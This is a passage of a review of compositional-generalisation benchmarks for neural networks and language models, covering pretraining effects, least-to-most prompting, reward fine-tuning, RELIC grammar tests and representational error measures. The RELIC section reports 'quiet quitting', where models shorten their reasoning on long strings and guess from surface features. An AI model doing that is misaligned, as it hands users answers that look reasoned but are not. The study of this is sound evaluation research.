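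A 2022 study by the creators of COGS and a third researcher measured how much this matters. They replaced each word that a test case depends on with something new to T5, in both the sentences and the logical forms. In one version, the replacements were strings of letters such as "bahufowu", which the researchers had checked did not appear in the pretraining text. In another, they were new entries in the model's vocabulary, each with a vector that pretraining had never adjusted. The researchers also tested the replacements in new sentences that used them in the same positions as in training.

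| Replacement | Whole generalisation set | Lexical cases (new positions) | Familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Strings of letters | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New entries, random vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New entries, average of existing vectors | 6% | 7% | 38% |

The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalise, by 14 to 19 points using the first method and about 51 using the second. However, with strings of letters, T5 did no worse in new positions than in familiar ones, so its lower score seems to come from difficulty handling odd words in any position. With new vocabulary entries, it did far worse in new positions, which is a failure to generalise. T5 could write the new entries, since about 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one.

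It is less clear that this failure shows what T5 would have done if it had not seen the words before. With new entries, a small T5 scored 75% without pretraining but only 28% with it. Pretraining therefore hurt performance here, perhaps because the pretrained layers had adapted to a certain kind of vector and the new vectors did not fit. The researchers say it is unclear what the equivalent of new entries would be for a person, whereas "bahufowu" is much like the invented words in experiments with children. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and also found that replacing words sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch.

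Orhan found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on computer code, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, so familiarity with English words cannot be the whole benefit of pretraining. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse.

### Least-to-most prompting

Larger language models can attempt a benchmark without fine-tuning, using a prompt that contains a few worked examples followed by a test item. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also show intermediate reasoning. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a step in which the model first breaks the problem into easier ones.

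For SCAN, they wrote one prompt with eight examples of how to break up a command and another with 14 worked translations. The command "look around right thrice and walk twice" is solved in these steps:

1. The model lists the simpler commands "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. It translates "look right" as a right turn followed by LOOK.
3. The program adds this answer to the prompt, and the model uses it to translate "look around right" as the same two actions repeated four times.
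4. The model continues through the list in the same way and finally translates the whole command.

The model wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them. With this method, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code got 99.7% of SCAN's length split right. It got 13 commands wrong. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", and in six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around", for example by repeating a pair of actions nine times instead of twelve. With the same 14 translations but no decomposition, it scored 16.2%. With decomposition, two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0% and 60.7%, so the method's accuracy also depends on the model.

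This method solves SCAN, but it does not test what the length split was designed to test. One of the eight decomposition examples, "look around right thrice and walk", contains the combination of "around" and "thrice" that the split withholds and, at 25 actions, belongs to the test set. The prompt shows how to break this command up but not how to translate it, yet breaking it up is much of what a network trained on the split has to work out. The shorthand also means that the model does not have to write long outputs. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and accuracy was the same on all the splits, as expected, since the model never uses their training sets. The result shows that the model can reliably apply a procedure that people have laid out for it.

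*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes the more elaborate version of least-to-most prompting that CFQ required. CFQ's questions are harder to break up than SCAN's commands, and its queries use more than 50 database types and relations, too many to demonstrate in one short prompt. The correct translation of a phrase can also depend on the question. For example, "art director" sometimes becomes a condition that a person is an art director, and sometimes a relation between that person and a particular film.

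The researchers therefore used a series of prompts to make the model parse each question into a tree. A program then compared this tree with those of 1,000 training questions, about 1% of the training set, and picked 4 to 35 of them that covered as many of the new tree's parts as possible. The model answered a sequence of simpler but complete questions before the full one, so that each phrase had some context.

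This method averaged 95.0% on the three MCD splits, compared with 90.9% for LeAR, the best earlier system. On a sample of 500 questions from MCD1, it scored 94.4%, compared with 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8% for prompting with plain examples. The researchers had replaced Freebase's long identifiers with readable names, but the same change raised T5-base's score by at most two points. A similar method scored 99.2% on COGS, using the simpler notation without numbered variables.

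Drozdov and colleagues thought the model had not memorised the test data, because plain examples worked less well and because the model also had to answer intermediate questions that it could not have seen. The readable names are further evidence against memorisation, since the published answers do not contain them. Familiarity with English and with query languages surely helped, but the experiment does not measure how much. By 2022, language models had solved SCAN and COGS, and had nearly solved CFQ, using prompts that researchers designed for the task.

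### Fine-tuning with rewards

Fine-tuned models give different results. In May 2026, Fu and Liu compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are similar in size. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of the correct output. In reinforcement learning, it writes complete answers and receives a reward for each.

The reinforcement learning method samples eight answers to each question and gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A variant gives partial credit for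 the right symbols and for the right pattern of symbols. Both versions start from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning.

The table includes GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography with database queries as answers. The reinforcement learning scores are for the simple reward.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, rewards | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
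| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, MCD average | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Rewards raised scores on every test, but mostly by one to four points. Partial credit made little difference except on SCAN's length split, where it raised Llama's score to 23.4%. Fu and Liu take the larger gains on that split as a sign that rewards particularly help with longer outputs. But a model that handles the length and fails only on the missing combination would also be expected to score near 20%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) traces the split's difficulty to that missing combination.

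Fu and Liu also let the models answer each command ten times and counted a success if any answer was right. On the length split, Llama's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning rose from 11.0% with one attempt to 23.8% with ten. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, it was 23.9% with one attempt and 24.4% with ten. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without teaching it to handle many new commands.

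The "turn left" scores are surprisingly low. Lake and Baroni's small recurrent network scored 90% on this split in 2018, well above both of these much larger pretrained models. Fine-tuning on a split and prompting with a few examples are such different tests that a model's score on one does little to predict its score on the other.

### RELIC: a new grammar in every prompt

Another response to pretraining is to invent a language that the model cannot have seen in training and describe it in the prompt. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RELIC* ("Recognition of Languages In-Context"). The model receives a context-free grammar and a string of symbols, and has to decide whether the grammar generates the string. Because the grammar comes without examples, the task tests whether a model can apply given rules to combinations it has not seen, rather than whether it can learn rules from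 data.

A program creates each grammar from numbered words (t1, t2, …) and numbered categories. It randomly chooses rules that rewrite a category as two categories and rules that rewrite a category as one word, then removes any that can never help produce a complete string. The same grammar is very unlikely to appear twice, since even three categories and three words allow at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) grammars.

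The benchmark has 200 grammars, with fewer than 500 rules of each kind. For each grammar, the program tries to produce ten valid strings of every length from 1 to 50 by choosing among a category's rules with equal probability. It also makes ten invalid strings of each length by stringing words together at random and discarding any that the grammar can generate. These invalid strings are fairly easy to reject compared with strings that are valid except for one small error.

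Here are the relevant rules from one prompt, with letters in place of the numbered categories:

- S → A B
- A → C A | t23
- B → t4
- C → t30 | t24

Given the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", GPT-4.1 mini listed the places where S could divide it. It found that A can produce the first four words, by using A → C A three times and then A → t23, and that B can produce the last word. It correctly answered yes.

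Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025. They gave valid and invalid strings equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the models (o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek model) are trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 48.8% |
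| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-weight version | 47.9% |

Several models did well on small grammars and short strings. But accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of two-category rules, and every model was at or below chance when this number approached 500. Accuracy also fell quickly once strings had more than 5 to 15 words, depending on the model. Some models were strongly biased towards one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and mini accepted nearly every string of 50 words, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

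Fine-tuning the two Gemma models on 100 of the grammars, with the correct answers, made no significant difference, so misunderstanding the prompt was not the only reason they failed.

### Why longer strings need more reasoning

Standard parsing methods such as the inside algorithm have to consider every combination of a stretch of words and a point at which to divide it. A string of ℓ words has ℓ(ℓ² − 1)/6 of these combinations, which is 165 for 10 words and 20,825 for 50. With 500 rules that each rewrite one category as two, the 50-word string could require more than ten million checks.

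A model that reasons in text has to write out some equivalent of this work. Petty and colleagues cite theoretical results that put the number of steps needed between G·ℓ^1.7 and G·ℓ⁶, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string in words. Even at the lower rate, a 50-word string should need about 15 times as much reasoning as a 10-word string.

Instead, the models' reasoning was longest for strings of between 4 and 12 words, at around a tenth of what their limits allowed, and shortened for longer strings. To see what had changed, the researchers used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. Its classifications matched human ones in 83% of a sample of 62 responses. The models often tried to derive short strings or prove that no derivation existed, but as strings got longer, they increasingly guessed from features such as length. The DeepSeek model once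 correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked the word t27, which was not in the grammar.

Petty and colleagues call this change "quiet quitting". For o3 and o4-mini, whose full reasoning OpenAI does not reveal, they infer it from the number of tokens alone. The inference is plausible but not certain, because the theoretical requirement applies to a method that works on every string, and some invalid strings have a short disproof, for instance when no rule allows the last word to end a sentence. But a model that found such disproofs should have had high accuracy on long invalid strings without rejecting valid ones, and the models' overall accuracy on long strings was close to chance.

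RELIC rules out memorised answers, but models may still be familiar with the task. Parsing algorithms appear in many textbooks, so success shows that a model can apply a known method to a new grammar, not that it could have invented the method. The scores are for models from spring 2025, so they are not evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

### Newer models and richer tasks

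Somewhat newer models show a similar decline as grammars grow. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a grammar whose rules come in pairs, one for each of two invented languages. The model had to translate a sentence from one language into the other, which makes the task closer to SCAN and COGS than RELIC is. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew towards 10,000 rules.

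Giving the two languages different word orders made almost no difference, so GPT-5 could rearrange phrases by rule. It had more trouble when verbs in the target language had to agree with their subjects, or when the target language used a less common script. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing words and leaving words untranslated. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the right entries in a long prompt.

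In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) asked models to write programs for a simulated robot in a language defined in the prompt. They replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless strings and allowed up to ten levels of nesting. They scored each program on whether it obeyed the grammar, had the right effect and matched the instructions exactly in structure.

| Model | Obeys the grammar | Right effect | Exact structure |
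|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 60.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0% | 34.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-5-mini's 6.0% may be low partly because this measure counts programs as wrong if they reached the right result by a simpler route. In Li, Chen and Yu's own comparison, restoring the English keywords raised one model's scores by only 1.5 to 4 points on 200 programs, which gives little support to their conclusion that models depend heavily on familiar keywords. Nesting mattered much more, since the same model matched the exact structure in 39% of programs with up to two levels of nesting but in only 0.5% with up to twenty.

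*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) partly answers whether such failures reflect a limit on ability or on effort. The researchers tested models on languages ranging from those simpler than context-free languages to those that require a general-purpose computer. Accuracy fell as the languages became more complex, but it kept improving as the models did more reasoning, and the researchers found no ceiling. They estimate that reliable performance would take a prohibitive amount of computation, whereas ordinary programs do the same tasks with a tiny fraction of it. A parser is a short program, so a model that can write and run code doesn't need to work through millions of checks in words.

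## What the benchmarks share and where they differ

A grammar generates the data in all six main benchmarks, so the researchers know the structure of every example. The designs have little else in common, and the same score can mean quite different things from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | Recursion | Vocabulary | Output | Withheld from training | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
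| SCAN | No | 13 words, 6 actions | Action sequence | Longer commands, or combinations such as "jump twice" | JUMP is an unfamiliar output symbol, and long commands also contain new combinations |
| PCFG SET | Yes | 10 operations, 520 symbols | Edited string | Four pairs of operations, or inputs with more than eight operations | Long inputs are hard even after training on them |
| CFQ | Yes | Over 50 database types and relations, with placeholders for names | Database query | Combinations of rules, chosen by a program | Test queries are longer, and SPARQL spells out every conjunction |
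| COGS | Yes | 403 common nouns, 100 names, 113 verbs | Logical form with numbered variables | Words in new roles, modified subjects, deeper nesting | New variable numbers and a new order of parts |
| Lake and Baroni's episodes | Yes | A few words whose meanings change in each episode | Up to eight colours | Whole grammars | Most new grammars closely resemble practised ones |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's strings | No | 3 tokens | Next token | Nothing systematic | Test strings come from the training distribution |

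### The kind of grammar behind the answers

A context-free grammar describes a set of strings, but most of these benchmarks need a grammar for pairs of strings. A synchronous context-free grammar has two-sided rules, with one side building the input and the other the output. Each category on one side has exactly one partner on the other. SCAN needs slightly more than this, because "twice" repeats the output of a phrase. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, use a rule equivalent to

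X → ⟨X₁ twice, X₁ X₁⟩

Here X₁ occurs once in the input and twice in the output. If X₁ is the pair ⟨jump, JUMP⟩, the rule gives ⟨jump twice, JUMP JUMP⟩. Grammars that allow one-to-many links like this are quasi-synchronous. According to *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021), they drop the requirement that the input and output trees have the same shape.

A program by Qiu and colleagues found a quasi-synchronous grammar with 20 rules that can generate all of SCAN. The program starts with a separate rule for every training example, then repeatedly adds more general rules that make existing ones redundant, balancing the size of the grammar against its fit to the data. The researchers sampled 100,000 examples from the learned grammar and added them to T5's training data, which raised T5's accuracy on SCAN's length split from 14.4% to 99.2%. Moisio and colleagues object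 that this method works by recovering test items and training on them, so the network no longer has to generalise.

COGS does not fit a context-free grammar. In "hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁)", the hedgehog's variable has to be the same in both places. A context-free rule expands each category without regard to the rest of the string, so it cannot make two variables match in general. Tracking what each variable stands for is called variable binding. Moisio and colleagues note that earlier grammars for COGS left binding to a separate program that filled in the variables from word order. Their own grammar uses a more powerful formalism that handles binding itself, which made it easier to add new constructions.

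Qiu and colleagues instead rewrote the logical forms without variables. They describe the new forms as equivalent to the old ones, but Wu and colleagues point out that the variable-free notation cannot represent some of the meanings in COGS. CFQ's queries raise a similar problem because they contain variables and each database relation accepts only certain types of thing. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) uses a context-free grammar that combines variables and relations freely, then filters out the invalid queries.

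PCFG SET poses a different problem for the rules used by Qiu and colleagues. Those rules can only join strings, whereas the "swap" operation in PCFG SET exchanges symbols inside a string that other operations may have produced.

These differences matter most for methods with a built-in grammar, which may solve SCAN but need a new notation to work on COGS. Questions written by people are even harder for a grammar to cover. On three compositional splits of GeoQuery, the grammar learned by Qiu and colleagues' program could analyse only 29% to 61% of the test questions. For ordinary networks, however, the kind of mapping does not predict difficulty well. T5 scores about 83% on COGS with its variables, mostly by using words in new positions, but only 14% on SCAN's length split.

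### Changing one property at a time

Length, depth and the novelty of a combination often change together. In COGS and PCFG SET, for example, more deeply nested inputs are usually longer. SCAN has no recursion, so length and novelty are easier to separate.

SCAN's original length split changes both length and the way words are combined, because most of its test commands combine a verb with "around" and "thrice", which no training command does. To test length alone, one can keep the training set and score only the other 776 test commands. Each consists of two phrases that occur in training, and only the total length of its output, between 24 and 32 actions, is new.

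The word "turn" makes it possible to test the combination alone, because "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions but "turn around left thrice" takes only 12. The grammar generates 674 commands that contain this phrase, or the same phrase with "right", and need at most 22 actions. If a researcher removed these commands from the training set and tested a network on them, the test would combine "around" and "thrice" for the first time, but at lengths already covered in training. Comparing the two scores would show which change is harder for the network.

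Csordás and colleagues isolated length in another way, by raising the training limit to 26 actions so that training included the missing combination.

Researchers need to take the same care when they vary the training data. In all but one of Moisio and colleagues' 120 SCAN training sets, the average output had between 17.1 and 18.0 tokens. If the averages had differed more, the added phrases might have helped simply by giving the network practice with longer outputs. The exception was the set with no added phrases, which averaged 15.2 tokens, and Moisio and colleagues drew no conclusions from it alone.

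### Whether different benchmarks rank models alike

If the benchmarks measure the same ability, a model that does relatively well on one should do relatively well on the others. Sun, Williams and Hupkes tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* by training six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are artificial, while GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which the model must turn into database queries. The models were T5, BART, a Transformer and two LSTMs without pretraining, and a network with a built-in grammar for rearranging phrases.

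The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. For two splits, τ is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order on both, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.2 means that nine pairs have the same order and six are reversed.

| Comparison | Average τ |
|---|---|
| The same split, with different random seeds | 0.76 |
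| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
| Two splits of artificial data | 0.22 |
| One artificial and one human-written | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different way of splitting | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same way of splitting | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached a τ of 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. The dataset affected the ranking slightly more than the splitting method did. Two length splits may therefore measure different abilities, even though both test longer outputs. Replacing words with invented ones also changed the rankings. For SCAN's "turn left" split, the τ between the original and altered versions was below 0.3.

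The disagreement is largely about SCAN. Ten of the 18 splits are artificial, and eight of those come from SCAN, so 44 of the 45 pairs of artificial splits include at least one SCAN split. Some of SCAN's rankings are also poor evidence of how the models compare. On the "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five models scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues found no overall relationship between the difficulty of two splits and their agreement, but noise of this kind could still affect agreement between particular splits.

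The top-ranked model is more consistent across the splits. T5 had the highest score on 15 of the 18 and tied for the highest on another, which suggests that the benchmarks have something in common. But results vary enough between benchmarks that a small advantage on one is weak evidence of a general advantage in compositional generalisation. For instance, BART scored 78.6% on the COGS generalisation set, close to T5's 82.9%, but only 0.4% on the "jump" split.

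### What correct outputs can show

Even if the rankings agreed, they would measure only behaviour. Vegner and colleagues argue that what a score shows about a network's representations depends on whether the test requires systematicity. If a network can pass by using a shortcut, neither success nor failure is strong evidence about its representations.

If the test requires systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from a high score that the network has systematic representations. Showing that the network scored well without them would answer their challenge. A low score is ambiguous, because the network may lack such representations or fail to use the ones it has. Vegner and colleagues compare this to research on young children, who may understand something without showing it in a particular experiment.

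A model can encode the information a task requires without using it. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on a task with hidden variables that can combine in new ways. The correct variables could be read from the model's internal values, but it did not use them on new combinations and failed. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the variables directly. Yao and Koller's finding that BART's encoder preserves information its decoder does not use may be another example.

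A model can also predict well despite having a faulty representation. In another study that Vegner and colleagues discuss, a Transformer was trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan to give turn-by-turn directions. It predicted the turns very well, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

Willkomm and colleagues would therefore want an explicit grammar recovered from the network's computations. Two studies from 2026 have the more modest aim of finding properties of a network's vectors that predict its errors.

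### Homomorphism error

Montague's definition requires interpretation to be a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. An and Du (2026) apply this condition to a network's vectors in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. They train a small auxiliary function to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. The homomorphism error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors. A low error is meant to show that the network builds its representations compositionally.

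The researchers trained small Transformers on a language like SCAN, with verbs, "twice", "thrice" and the connector "then". In most training sets, commands had no more than two verbs, while test commands had five to twelve. The researchers inserted up to 15 meaningless words at random into the training commands. As this noise increased, the error for phrases with "twice" or "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level explained 73% of the variation in accuracy.

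The correlation is strong, but it covers a range of only five percentage points. The noise could also have affected the homomorphism error and the accuracy separately. An and Du therefore trained further networks with the homomorphism error added to the loss. These networks had lower errors and significantly higher accuracy (p = 0.023), which is better evidence than the correlation that the error affects accuracy.

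However, the definition of the error makes the result hard to interpret. An and Du take a phrase's vector to be the average of its parts' vectors. In the version they add to the loss, the auxiliary function receives both parts, so it could reach zero error for any network just by averaging them. The error may therefore partly measure how easily the function can learn to average a particular network's vectors. Adding the error to the loss could also help for some unrelated reason, such as discouraging large vectors. All the test commands are also longer than those in training, so the accuracies may reflect length as much as composition.

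### Interference between words

A network can store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions if the directions for different concepts overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, suggest that errors are more likely when a command combines words whose directions are close together. They first average each word's vector over the training commands that contain it. For a command with the distinct words 1 to n and word vectors aᵢ, the interference is

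max over i of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the sum covers every other word j in the command. Suppose the three words of "jump around left" have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The word that belongs to the last two pairs has the largest sum, 0.8, so the interference is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. An and Du's measure needs the vectors of whole phrases, but this one needs only those of single words, so it can predict errors on commands that the network has never processed.

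Lu and colleagues trained Transformers of four sizes on between 4% and 80% of SCAN's commands. In the 13 settings where accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, the networks were more often wrong on commands with more interference. The correlations between interference and correctness ranged from −0.04 to −0.28, so even the strongest corresponds to only about 8% of the variation in correctness.

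The measure is more useful for finding commands that are likely to fail. Lu and colleagues ranked the commands by interference and scored the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average proportion of failures among the top-ranked commands. A random ranking would score the same as the overall failure rate. The interference ranking scored 45.9% in a setting where 29.7% of commands failed, and 14.6% in another where 4.3% failed.

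The link between interference and correctness mostly persisted among commands with the same number of different words, so the number of words does not explain it. In 11 of the 13 settings, interference also correlated more strongly with correctness than did either word frequency or how often the words occurred together.

Another check suggests that the measure captures little about individual networks. The researchers compared 75 networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. For each network, they ranked all 75 sets of interference values from worst to best at predicting that network's errors. A network's own values ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference from chance is statistically significant, but other networks' values were nearly as good. Most of the predictive power therefore seems to come from properties that the networks share,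 such as which commands are difficult to learn from the training data.

Lu and colleagues also chose the training commands at random, so their networks had usually seen the kinds of combination that appeared in the test. Their results help explain errors on SCAN's random split but do not show that interference causes the failures on "jump" or "around right".

### Controls for a new dataset

Moisio and colleagues argue that no dataset can isolate compositionality, because it always occurs together with other properties, such as vocabulary and length. The designer has to vary or control those properties instead. The failures of earlier benchmarks suggest the following controls:

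- Include many other items of the same type as the withheld one. SCAN has only three other verbs from which to learn how "jump" behaves, and COGS has only three kinds of noun phrase.
- Use every output symbol in varied training examples, including variable numbers. Transformers nearly solved the "jump" split once "jump" translated into the familiar WALK, and COGS's deeper sentences require numbers that training never showed.
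- Test new combinations at familiar lengths, and longer outputs with familiar combinations. SCAN's length split mixes the two.
- Provide at least two output notations with the same meaning, and accept equivalent answers. A simpler notation for CFQ's queries greatly raised T5-base's accuracy.
- Run simple programs and deliberately limited networks on the test. A GRU that could not see its own earlier outputs still solved SCAN's random split.
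- Supply a second validation set that contains new combinations. Ordinary validation data could not show which of Csordás and colleagues' Transformers would handle longer commands.
- Make several splits to the same specification and train with several random seeds. Accuracy on CFQ differed widely between splits with almost the same divergence.
- For pretrained models, replace the key words with invented ones and test these in familiar positions too. T5 had trouble with strings such as "bahufowu" even where training had shown them.
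- Give people the same training examples where possible. Without Kim and Smolensky's experiments, it would be unclear whether people share the preference that COGS rewards on modified subjects.
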